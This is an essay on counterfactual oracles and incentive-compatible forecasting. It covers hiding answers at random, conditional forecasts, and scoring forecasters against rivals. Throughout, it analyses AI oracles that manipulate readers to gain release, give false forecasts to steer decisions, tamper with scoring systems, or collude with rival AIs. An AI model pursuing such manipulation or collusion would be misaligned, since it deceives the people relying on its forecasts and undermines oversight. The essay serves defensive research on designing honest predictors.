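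Their main worry was that an oracle would persuade people to release it. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released, after which it could collect the maximum reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its output would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to answer well. Scoring a few answers that nobody reads gives the oracle a reason to answer well.

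### How the random event works

Suppose the newspaper asks its AI for the probability of a bank run.

1. The AI writes down a forecast p.
2. A random device then hides the forecast with a small probability e.
3. If the device hides it, nobody reads it until the question has resolved. An automatic system then compares p with the outcome and gives the AI its Brier penalty.
4. Otherwise the AI receives a constant penalty c, whatever it wrote, and shuts down. Only then does the newspaper print p.

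Let u be the chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. The AI's expected penalty is

e × B(p, u) + (1 − e) × c

= e(p − u)² + e × u(1 − u) + (1 − e) × c.

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = u. The newspaper will usually print the forecast and depositors will react to it, but in those cases the penalty is c whether or not there is a run. McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event therefore holds in every case where the penalty depends on the forecast, and any strictly proper rule could replace the Brier penalty. If u is 0.30, reporting that a run is certain has an expected penalty of 0.7 in the hidden cases, compared with 0.21 for reporting 0.30.

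Since u doesn't depend on the report, there is exactly one best answer, even where the response function has several fixed points or none. Suppose the government that imposes social distancing when the forecast probability of an outbreak exceeds 0.5 does nothing without a forecast. An outbreak is then certain if nobody reads the report, so the oracle reports 1. The government reads this and prevents the outbreak, so the forecast is very useful even though it is completely wrong about what happens.

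Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its hidden value plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network was trained only on cases where the prediction was hidden. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. Once the network has learned the hidden profits exactly, each published prediction is too low by 30% of its own value, which gives an average squared error of about 19. For the company that would have made 6, only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after publication.

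### What has to hold

The random event must be independent of the answer. If the AI could influence whether the device hid its forecast, the constant c would affect its answers. With c = 0, the AI would look for answers that made hiding less likely, to avoid the penalty of 0.21. With c = 1, it would look for answers that made hiding more likely. Drawing a truly random number after the AI has answered prevents both.

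The AI must also aim only at its score on the current question. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a counterfactual oracle with longer-term aims could distort its answers to get questions it prefers. Suppose it wants a low total penalty over many questions. Overstating a risk by ten points adds 0.01 to its penalty if the answer stays hidden. But people read most of its answers, and what they read affects what they ask next. Replacing a later question about a coin toss with one about an event that has a 10% chance would reduce the penalty by 0.16 if that later answer stayed hidden. The overstatement would therefore lower the total penalty on average if it raised the chance of such a replacement by more than about six percentage points.

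Finally, the hidden forecast must stay in secure storage, and the scoring system must resist tampering. In the discussion thread *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one commenter objects that this shifts the problem from the AI manipulating people to the AI manipulating the scoring system, and that people can't check for tampering because they have promised not to look. A system that compares a stored number with an outcome gives the AI much less to exploit than a human reader does, so the objection seems to lower confidence in the design without removing its advantage. The analysis also depends on the AI aiming for the score its developer specified, which training may not ensure.

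In practice, someone also has to find out the true answer in the hidden cases. The oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test it when they can't see the oracle's forecast.

### One scored answer in every hundred

On average, the AI answers 1/e questions for each score it gets. With e at 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 100,000 questions. Raising e to 10% cuts this to 10,000, but the newspaper then gets no forecast one time in ten.

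Armstrong and O'Rourke set the score for published answers to zero. A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* points out that an AI learning from its scores would then see mostly uninformative zeros. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, and an event has a 0.30 chance of happening when nobody reads the answer, reporting 0.40 lowers the expected score by 0.01 for a hidden answer but by only 0.0001 across all answers. Random variation in the scores could easily obscure that difference. Another commenter suggests skipping the training update whenever people read the answer. That removes the noise, but the AI still learns from only one answer in a hundred.

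Past records would be much easier to train on, and the AI can't have influenced their outcomes either, but they describe a world where nobody expected a forecast from this AI. Depositors who check the newspaper's forecast every morning may behave differently on a day without one than depositors who had never seen one. When the random event withholds an answer, the AI is scored on what happens in the current world, where people are used to its forecasts and only that one is missing.

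*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives a second reason, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Any question might be used for training, and the random device decides whether it is only after the AI has answered. If the AI can't predict the draw, it can't behave well on training questions and differently on the rest. The AI also keeps learning as the world changes. The guarantee covers the questions the AI sees but not the outcomes, which still differ between hidden and published forecasts.

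Medicine has a close counterpart. Doctors use a risk score called ASPRE to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Refitting the score on women who took aspirin because of it would make high-risk women look safe. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes refitting the score only on randomly chosen patients whom doctors treat according to ordinary best practice, without calculating a score for them.

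These patients are worse off because doctors target their treatment less accurately. But if too few are held out, the new score is worse for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm to a population of N people need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3). A population eight times as large would then have four times the total harm and half the harm per person. They argue that failing to hold patients out is often unethical, because the alternatives spread the errors over the whole population.

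Statistical methods can recover some of the lost data. According to *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025), evaluating a model only on a trial's untreated group is unbiased but ignores everyone who received treatment. The paper reweights the treated patients so that they resemble people with and without the outcome in an untreated population, and this helped to pick the better model. The method depends on treating some people and not others, but a printed bank forecast reaches all the depositors at once, so each hidden forecast yields a single outcome.

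Developers sometimes hide all of a model's answers for a while before they start using it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness on 1 September 2022, while officials continued to allocate help by the existing process. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Twelve had received rental assistance under the existing process, so some people still got help even though the model's answers were hidden. Such a test corresponds to setting e to 1 for a year. It produces scores quickly, but nobody benefits from the forecasts during the test.

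### Correct for a world the reader isn't in

Doctors deciding whom to treat often want the answer this oracle gives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, whose doctors treat more intensively the higher the score. A score of about 30% would still be accurate after the doctors acted on it, but the patient would get too little treatment. A score of 50% would lead to more intensive treatment and so turn out too high. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future dangers, where the best forecasts are those that prove false because people act on them.

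If the chance of a bank run is 0.30 when nobody reads the forecast, the oracle reports 0.30. Publishing that figure reassures some depositors, and the chance falls to f(0.30) = 0.246, so the forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high. The score-maximising AI, which announced that a run was certain, happens to have exactly the same error. But the counterfactual oracle gains nothing from its error and doesn't push the bank towards a run. It doesn't protect the bank either. If the unread chance were 0.75, it would report 0.75, and the chance would rise to about 0.77.

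*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that anyone who asks a question knows they will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false from the start and the answer "describes the wrong world". A philosopher who wants beliefs to fit the facts should share some of this dissatisfaction. Konek and Levinstein's rule S, which judges a credence by the chances that hold once someone has it, ranks 0.246 above 0.30 after publication. Scoring the oracle only when nobody reads its answer avoids rewarding it for the answer's consequences, but the published answer still doesn't fit the facts.

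One reply is to print the forecast with its condition attached, as "30% if nobody had read this." That statement is true, but to decide whether to withdraw their money today, depositors would also need to know how the other depositors will react. They might also react differently to the longer sentence than to a bare 30%, which gives a new response function.

A better reply is to ask questions whose answers are useful in either world. Armstrong later ran a contest for questions to put to such oracles. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions asked what people would have achieved if they had done a piece of work themselves. Suppose a team wants a mathematical proof that would take it a year to write. The team commits to spending the year on the problem if the device hides the oracle's answer, which happens 1% of the time, and the oracle predicts what the team would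 write. In the other 99% of cases, the team reads the predicted proof at once and can use it, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the answer was hidden.

### Asking again

When the device hides an answer, people still want to know it, and the obvious thing to do is to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. Suppose the newspaper puts the same question to a second oracle whenever the device hides the first one's answer, and that the second has its own random event with e at 1%. The second oracle earns a score only if both answers stay hidden, so it reports 0.30. The first oracle earns a score if its own answer stays hidden, but in 99% of those cases depositors read the second oracle's 0.30. The chance of a run is then 0.246, so the first oracle's best answer is

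0.99 × 0.246 + 0.01 × 0.30 ≈ 0.247.

The newspaper usually prints this first answer, which lowers the chance of a run to about 0.20. If the newspaper allowed a third attempt, the first oracle would report about 0.20 instead. If it kept asking until it had an answer to print, readers would always see an answer, and the only consistent answers would be the three fixed points.

A rule against repeating questions is hard to enforce because differently worded questions can reveal the same information. Rubi and Johannes point out that people may rephrase a question or break it into parts, and that the answers to different questions are often connected. If the newspaper hides the forecast of a run but prints a forecast that the bank's shares will halve, depositors can guess much of the hidden forecast. A single random draw should therefore cover every related question. The original design permits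 this, since the oracle can answer many questions under one random event and receive the sum of their scores, but it is difficult to decide in advance which questions are related.

### Two oracles that read each other

Rubi and Johannes describe a version of the problem that no single developer can fix. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will read its own answer, but its prediction accounts for people reading the other oracle's answer.

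The same thing can happen with two newspapers covering the bank. Suppose depositors who can see only one forecast react to it according to f. The first AI starts with 0.30. The second expects depositors to read that, so it reports 0.25. The first then revises its answer to 0.20, and the forecasts continue through 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11 towards 0.1. Each AI predicts a world it can't influence, but together they arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. The forecasts follow the same path as retraining, starting from the unread chance, so an unread chance above 0.6 would have led to 0.9 instead.

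Rubi and Johannes conclude that two such oracles can agree only at a fixed point. This is true if f is increasing. If a = f(b), b = f(a) and a > b, then f(a) > f(b), so b > a, which is a contradiction. The conclusion is false for self-defeating forecasts. In the social distancing example, one oracle can report 0 while the other reports 1. If the government sees only the 0, it does nothing and the outbreak happens. If it sees only the 1, it prevents the outbreak. Each oracle is right about the world in which its own answer stays hidden, although no fixed point exists.

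This can happen even if the AIs don't reason about each other. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that oracles with separate random events will learn from each other's published answers, since those answers still affect the outcomes. It suggests that developers share one random number generator, so that all the answers are hidden together. Without a shared generator, they could train only on questions where every answer happened to stay hidden. With e at 1%, that is one question in 10,000 for two oracles and one in a million for three. But sharing a generator means persuading competitors to withhold their forecasts at the same moments, and analysts and prediction markets would still publish theirs.

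*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds the same problem with models that predict what would happen under stated conditions. It suggests asking the model to predict what happens in a world where people were told to ignore its output based on a random number, because a deceptive model couldn't manipulate a truly random number. But other predictive models in that world might still predict that people will read the output and base their own predictions on it. The paper is "generally pessimistic" about the approach for this reason.

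Heitzig proposes publishing the whole path as a range. The oracle starts with the chance of a run if it gives no answer, then adds the chances that reports within the range would produce, until the range stops growing. In the bank-run example it would announce "between 10% and 30%". As long as the reaction to a range stays within the span of reactions to its individual values, the true chance will lie inside the announced range, even if readers settle on a narrower part of it. The oracle has no choice over its answer, because a rule fixed in advance determines it.

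The range is wide and depends heavily on the chance of the event when nobody reads the report. If that chance is 0.59, the range is 0.1 to 0.59, but if it is 0.61, the range is 0.61 to 0.9. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to reports it never makes, which Heitzig lists as an open problem. The original design avoids this problem because its oracle only has to predict what happens when people see nothing.

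### Imagining no oracle, or a simpler one

If other oracles cause the leaks, the forecast could instead describe a world without oracles. Rubi and Johannes consider two versions. In the first, the oracle predicts a world without itself. People there would still want an answer to an important question, so they would probably build another oracle and ask it. That oracle would reason the same way, and the chain of predictions could end at a fixed point again.

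In the second version, nobody in the imagined world can build an oracle. This stops the chain but makes the world very different from ours. Research from a world without AI might be useful, but that world would have no useful policies for delaying the release of dangerous AI. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since markets and human analysts make predictions too. No random event can produce such a world, so there are no outcomes to train on.

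A related problem affects designs in which the answer is hidden only hypothetically. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the answer disappears only in the world that the AI uses for planning. People can therefore read every real answer, but no real hidden case tests whether the AI understands a world where nobody reads its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise allows questions that assume the AI's output gets deleted, but warns that any probability could seem valid if the assumption contradicts the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the release of an answer as an intervention whose effects the AI can predict.

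The more workable alternative is to imagine that a simpler oracle answers instead and always gives the same probabilities. If the simple oracle always gives 0.5, the newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a run after depositors have read a forecast of 0.5. That chance is 0.476. People in the imagined world then have a forecast, as we do, so they have no reason to build a replacement. A developer can also train this version with real data by occasionally printing the simple oracle's forecast instead of the AI's.

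The AI's answer now depends on which simple forecast is chosen. The AI would report 0.158 if the simple forecast were 0.2 instead of 0.5, and 0.718 if it were 0.7. Rubi and Johannes note that letting the AI influence this choice would be dangerous. Printing the answer still changes the chance of a run, as in the original design, so readers again get a forecast that is correct for a world slightly different from their own.

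### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle. People read its answers, and it earns a score every time. It chooses from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe, such as yes and no. A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. This design doesn't require hiding any answers, but the oracle can again gain by influencing the outcome.

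Limiting the AI to a short list of answers may help little with this, as the bank run shows. Suppose the AI can say only whether there will be a run, and it earns a point for being right. It would be right 91.9% of the time if it said no and 94.6% of the time if it said yes, so it says yes and the bank probably fails. Without any prediction, the chance of a run would have been only 30%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge the problem and recommend using this oracle only for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The bank-run question fails that test, because the best answer is "no" if nobody hears it and "yes" if people do. To apply the test, the newspaper would already need a fair idea of how depositors would react.

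Short answers can also combine into a longer message. If five bits is the longest message that people are sure is safe, they might ask two oracles for five bits each to choose among 1,024 possibilities. Together, the answers could form a dangerous message, and both oracles would gain if it led to their release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to check and score each answer before asking for the next one.

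## Forecasts for each possible response, and forecasters paid to beat a rival

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its readers still have to work out what will happen once they have read it. If a forecast affects the outcome only through how people respond to it, it is more useful to ask for a conditional forecast, which is a set of forecasts, one for each possible response. For example, a government could ask how likely an outbreak is with social distancing and how likely it is without. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes conditional forecasts when it predicts global temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

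### When a correct conditional forecast exists

In the outbreak example, the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, which makes every single-number forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by forecasting the risk under each policy separately and letting the government pick the policy with the lower risk. The correct forecasts are then a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government imposes distancing and no outbreak follows, as forecast. The forecasts remain correct after they are published because they affect which policy the government chooses, but not what either policy would lead to.

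Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives a less extreme version, where the risk is 80% without the intervention and 25% with it. If a single forecast is above 50%, the government intervenes and the risk falls to 25%. If it is lower, the risk stays at 80%. No single number is therefore right, but a forecast that gives both risks is right whatever the government decides.

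This works if every causal path from the forecast to the outcome runs through the response, and the response and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Each response a then has a fixed probability q(a) of leading to the event, and the forecast can't change it. If there is a hidden common cause, the forecast can change how often the event follows a given response by changing which cases get that response. Suppose doctors judge a patient's strength by eye, and a gloomy forecast leads them to operate on weaker patients than they otherwise would. The survival rate among patients who have surgery then depends on the forecast, even though the surgery works as before.

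Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is the right one if we know only which things can influence which. It guarantees a correct conditional forecast for every system that fits the causal diagram. Without it, at least one such system has none, because we can always build a self-defeating forecast along the extra path. Other systems with the same diagram may still have one. For example, the share-price forecast influences the market directly, but 0.4 is still correct.

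Some forecasters avoid the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. A 2021 study of Covid forecasts for Germany and Poland used horizons so short that policy changes nobody yet knew about would hardly affect the numbers. Short horizons are sensible for planning hospital beds, but they don't help a government decide which policy to adopt.

### A lie that nobody tests

Paying for conditional forecasts creates a new problem. Suppose a company can run only one of two projects. Project A has a 50% chance of succeeding and project B has a 1% chance. The manager asks a forecaster for both probabilities and picks the project with the higher forecast. He charges the forecaster the Brier penalty on that project alone, because he will never see how the other would have turned out.

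An honest forecaster reports a 0.5 chance of success for A and 0.01 for B. The manager picks A, and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0 for A and still reports 0.01 for B, the manager picks B, and the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The lie cuts the expected penalty by 96% and the company's chance of success by 98%. The false forecast for A is never tested, because the manager doesn't pick A.

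Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010, with an example in which the two actions succeed 50% and 25% of the time. They proved that if the client always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster reliably reveal which action is best.

The problem appears in the outbreak example too. If the government chooses the policy with the lower forecast, honest forecasts lead it to adopt distancing, with a 25% risk of an outbreak and an expected penalty of 0.1875. A forecaster who instead claims that the risk is 90% with distancing and 80% without it gets the government to do nothing. The chance of an outbreak is then 80%, as forecast, and the expected penalty falls to 0.16.

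*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit where patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. Honest conditional forecasts lead the hospital to give extra care, and the forecaster's expected penalty is then 0.16. By claiming that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the forecaster can get the hospital to withhold it, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.09.

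In all these cases the forecast for the response that people choose is still correct. Boeken and colleagues show that it can be wrong if the audience reacts in unusual ways. Suppose the event has a 50% chance under one response and a 25% chance under another, and the audience picks the first unless the forecast for it is at most 40% and the forecast for the second is at least 40%. Honest forecasts lead to the first response and an expected penalty of 0.25. Reporting 40% for both leads to the second response, where the forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points but the expected penalty is only 0.21. If the audience ignores the forecasts a third of the time and picks at random, the false report still has the lower expected penalty, about 0.22 compared with 0.24.

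Their impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose a scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty, gives a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event a better score than a correct forecast of a hard one. Then for some audience, the best-scoring conditional forecast is wrong about a response that occurs, even though each response has fixed effects. The proof uses a contrived audience, and a manager who simply picks the better-looking project gives the forecaster a reason to lie only about the rejected project. But a designer who doesn't know how people will choose can't rely on an ordinary scoring rule.

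### Paying for good results

One solution is to give the forecaster the same interests as the client. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that paying the forecaster in proportion to the client's utility, a numerical measure of how good the client finds the result, removes the reason to lie about which action is best. In the example, the forecaster could receive 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its expected payment is then 0.5 if the manager picks A and 0.01 if she picks B.

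This payment doesn't reward accuracy. Reporting 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B earns as much as reporting the truth, because the manager still picks A. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small payment for accuracy on the chosen action. If utility and the accuracy score both run from 0 to 1, and any two actions differ in expected utility by more than a known amount Δ, they multiply the accuracy score by Δ. The accuracy payment is then always too small to make up for steering the client to a worse action.

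The two projects differ by 0.49, so Δ could be 0.4. If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty, an honest forecaster scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8. Overstating A at 0.9 scores 0.736, and misleading the manager into picking B scores about 0.41. The theorem's limit on Δ is cautious, since in this example misleading the manager would score higher than honesty only if Δ were at least just over 2. The forecaster can still give a false forecast for B without penalty, as long as it stays below the forecast for A.

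The limit matters more when the forecast covers details that the client cares little about. Suppose one treatment saves 60% of patients and another saves 59.9%, but the first causes a mild rash half the time and the second never does. If the accuracy score also covers the rash, the forecaster gains a quarter of the weight on accuracy by steering the doctor to the second treatment, and loses only 0.001 in survival. To prevent this, the weight has to be below about 0.004, which leaves the forecaster little reason to get the details right.

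Hudson objects that people find it very hard to specify their utility over every possible outcome. The client could instead rate only the outcome that occurs, after it has occurred, but this rewards a powerful forecaster for bringing about whatever the client will rate highly. Hudson points out that some outcomes might change what the client values or prevent her from reporting it honestly. Utility payments are safe only to the extent that the rating matches what the client wants.

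### Paying only for the gap

The forecaster lies about project A to reduce the part of the Brier penalty that comes from the event's own uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the other part, the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which they call the divergence.

The client doesn't know the true probability, but she can estimate the squared gap without bias if she observes at least two independent outcomes after the same forecast and response. With n outcomes, of which a fraction m are successes, the estimate for a forecast p is

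(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

For two outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, this is the product of the two errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p). If each outcome has probability q of being 1, the average error is q − p, and because the outcomes are independent, the average product is (q − p)². A single estimate can be far off, and even negative, but only the average matters to a forecaster that maximises its expected score.

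This also works for single-number forecasts, provided a correct one exists. If many similar banks received the same forecast, the newspaper's AI would have an expected penalty of zero for forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and a positive expected penalty for any other forecast. It would stop forecasting that a run was certain, but it would have no reason to prefer any one of the three correct forecasts.

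Emily would turn down her bribe under this scheme. Her expected penalty includes only the gap for the child in front of her, and that gap is smallest when she believes what she sees. She can consider every effect of her beliefs and still believe what she sees, because she now aims for fit with the facts instead of accuracy. One can therefore reject the bribe and remain a consequentialist by changing what counts as a good result.

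The scheme has two weaknesses. First, it needs independent outcomes, but many important events happen only once, and the outcomes at two branches of the same bank aren't independent. Second, it removes the reward for lying about project A but doesn't penalize the lie. A forecaster who calls A hopeless and is honest about B has a gap of zero, the same as a completely honest one, so the manager has to hope that an indifferent forecaster tells the truth.

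### Why one refit can be enough

Conditional forecasts also simplify retraining. If each response has fixed effects, the forecast can change how often people choose a response but not what follows from it. Suppose the manager picks the better-looking project 90% of the time and the other 10%. With enough records, half the A projects and 1% of the B projects will have succeeded, whatever the first forecast was. Refitting once on these records gives the correct forecast, and refitting again leaves it unchanged.

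Boeken and colleagues conclude that the refitted forecast is correct, performatively stable and performatively optimal. They present this as resolving the conflict between stability and optimality that Perdomo and colleagues found in 2020. The theorem requires every response to have some chance of occurring after every forecast, so it doesn't cover the hospital that stopped treating fast-growing tumours.

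The meaning of "optimal" also changes in the theorem, from having the lowest Brier penalty to having the smallest gap. Under the manager's 90–10 rule, honest forecasts have an expected Brier penalty of 0.226, while falsely calling A hopeless has one of 0.059. The lie is still optimal in the original sense, so an AI that learned by comparing the Brier scores of its published forecasts would still discover it. Refitting avoids the lie because it doesn't compare those scores.

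### Testing every option now and then

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), make the client test her options at random. She gives every action some chance, and divides the score for the action she takes by the chance it had. With the 90–10 rule, the expected penalty for honest forecasts is

0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0099/0.1) ≈ 0.26.

The chances cancel, so the forecaster's expected penalty counts both projects in full, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing which one the manager prefers. Calling A hopeless now has an expected penalty of 0.51. Randomising alone doesn't remove the incentive to steer, as the example of the audience that picks at random a third of the time showed, so the division is needed too.

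Chen and colleagues prove that any scheme that strictly rewards honesty about all the options must give each option some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that the client will certainly not take, nothing that happens can test their disagreement, so the client can't give both of them a strict reason to report what they believe.

The drawback is that rarer tests carry higher stakes. If the manager picks B only once in a thousand times, she has to multiply its penalty by 1,000. As the chance of an action approaches zero, the most the client could lose grows without limit. For a client with a fixed budget, Chen and colleagues suggest giving each action the smallest chance the budget allows and adding the remaining probability to her favourite.

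She also has to keep her word when the draw selects a project that will almost certainly fail. Chen and colleagues admit that for a manager choosing whom to hire, this is "simply not credible behavior". The counterfactual oracle also relies on a rare random event, but that event only leaves the client without an answer, whereas here she might have to give a patient the wrong treatment. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact chance they gave to each action, and that training an AI on very rare events takes a very large amount of data.

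### Scoring each forecaster against a rival

Hudson's proposal needs neither a second outcome nor a random choice. The client asks two forecasters for conditional forecasts and gives each one its own score minus its rival's. (With more than two, she subtracts the average score of the others.) If the forecasters report r and s for the action she takes, and the true chance of success is q, the first forecaster's expected relative penalty is

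B(r, q) − B(s, q) = (r − q)² − (s − q)².

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) is the same for both, so it cancels. If the rival is honest, s equals q and only (r − q)² is left. Boeken and colleagues want to score this gap. Here the rival's penalty, instead of the second outcome, measures the event's uncertainty.

The best possible result against an honest rival is therefore zero, and a forecaster can get it by being honest, whichever project the manager picks. If it persuades her to pick B, its own penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.01, but so does its rival's. Making the world less predictable doesn't help either, since it raises both penalties equally.

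This explains why honesty is an equilibrium, a situation in which neither forecaster can do better by changing only its own report, but it doesn't rule out equilibria in which both lie. To rule those out, Hudson's main theorem also requires the client to judge each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts and take the action that then looks best.

Suppose both forecasters call A hopeless. If either switched to reporting 50%, the manager would pick A. The switcher would do better than its rival, with an expected penalty of 0.25 against 0.5. Now suppose both claim that B succeeds 60% of the time. If either corrected its forecast to 1%, the manager would still pick B because of the other's claim, and the corrected forecast's expected penalty would be 0.35 lower than the false one's. Hudson proves in general that a forecaster can gain by abandoning either kind of lie, so in every equilibrium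 the client takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about it.

The forecasters may still be somewhat wrong about the actions the manager rejects, but large errors are risky. Suppose B succeeds 45% of the time and one forecaster reports 0%. Its rival can report 51% for B, which makes the manager pick B over A. The rival is then off by 6 percentage points and the first forecaster by 45, so the rival gains about 0.2.

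When two experts disagree, a client may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson shows that, with two forecasters, the client can use the average instead if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition, as those of anyone who maximises expected utility do. She can also believe one forecaster at random, or take any action on which the forecasts differ. This last rule makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium, but if the forecasters make even tiny mistakes, it picks an action for reasons unrelated to how good it is.

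Competition also makes randomising safer. A client who wants reliable forecasts for several actions can randomise among only those she would find acceptable if she knew the truth, so she never has to try a terrible one. This matters when a developer uses the forecasts to train another AI, because that AI learns from the forecasts for actions it didn't take.

Hudson's uniqueness theorem covers scoring rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters symmetrically. Suppose that, for any preferences the client might have, there is a way of choosing actions that makes such a rule lead to the best action and honest forecasts for it. Then each forecaster's score must be its own proper score minus the average of its rivals' proper scores, plus possibly a term that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson infers that developers are unlikely to create incentives for honest conditional forecasts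 by accident. The theorem doesn't exclude utility payments, which don't treat outcomes symmetrically, or estimates of the gap, which need more than one outcome.

### What happened in training

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated client with randomly generated preferences used the forecasts to choose an action, usually one that scored well on those preferences.

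Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score and let the training gradient include each forecast's effect on the client's choice, to create a strong incentive to manipulate. One group of models trained with no protection against manipulation. Another competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. A third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model, and then trained each against the other.

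The unprotected models became the most accurate about the actions the client took, because they influenced her to take predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's utility levelled off. Under both kinds of competition, accuracy across all eight actions kept improving, and the client ended up with significantly higher utility.

Manipulation also reinforced itself. The less accurate a model's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the model to keep the client away from that action, which in turn weakened the incentive to correct the forecast.

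A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two kinds of competition with removing the forecast's effect on the choice from the gradient, which resembles training on historical records. Competition against an identical copy gave almost the same results as this removal. Competition between the two dropout forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and gave the client more utility. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because training then rewards the more accurate forecast for getting an action tested.

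The similarity between the identical copy and the altered gradient follows from the formula. If D(a) is the chance that the client takes action a, a model's expected reward is the sum over actions of

D(a) × (own score − copy's score).

When the two forecasts are the same, the bracket is zero for every action, so a small change in D(a) has no effect on the reward. The remaining gradient is the same as with a stop-gradient on the client's choice. In this form, competition is another way to hold people's behaviour fixed during training. But competition also changes which report scores best, which a stop-gradient doesn't do, so it also affects a forecaster that searches for the best-scoring report.

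The results held up when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more competitors, or trained the models on historical data beforehand. The simulated client usually had some chance of choosing each action, so every forecast was occasionally checked against an outcome, which makes honesty easier to learn than under the conditions of the main theorem. The results also didn't change much when she considered only actions with above-median expected utility. These experiments show that the incentive works on small networks trained by gradient descent, but they don't involve a capable model that can reason about its rival.

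### When the rival knows less

The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them instead knows nothing and reports 0.5 for everything, its Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it is the same as subtracting a constant. The better-informed forecaster then again prefers whichever action is easiest to predict.

An expert can also gain by lying when the forecast she has to beat is only slightly wrong, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. In their decision markets, experts take turns revising conditional forecasts, and each is paid according to how much she improved on the previous forecast. Suppose the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly and the manager hires B, she earns nothing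 because she didn't change B's figure. If she pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's figure.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the rival in Hudson's scheme reports 60% for A and 80% for B. If the manager averages the forecasts, the expert can report 70% for A and anything below 50% for B. The manager then hires the worse developer, and the expert beats her rival by 0.01. Judging each developer by the more favourable forecast prevents this, because B is still judged by the rival's 80%. To get A hired, the expert would have to report 81% for A, which would be a bigger error than her rival's. But if the rival had reported 50% for A, the expert could report 81% and still beat her rival by about 0.03. The protection gets weaker as the rival's errors get larger.

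Hudson lists differences in knowledge as an open problem and suggests getting both forecasts from the same model, so that they are based on the same information. This is probably the best available answer, but it makes collusion more likely.

### When the rivals cooperate

Two forecasters can't collude to raise their total score, because their scores always add up to zero. With three or more forecasters and a client who uses the average forecast, cooperation even helps keep them honest. One forecaster alone may be unable to move the average enough to expose a lie, but several can do it together. Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the paper, proves that forecasters therefore stay honest about which action is best when groups can coordinate.

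Collusion becomes a problem when the forecasters want something besides a good score. If two AIs both wanted the manager to pick B, they could agree to call A hopeless without lowering their scores, since each would still score zero. Either one could gain 0.25 by breaking the agreement, so the scoring scheme relies on the AIs not trusting each other.

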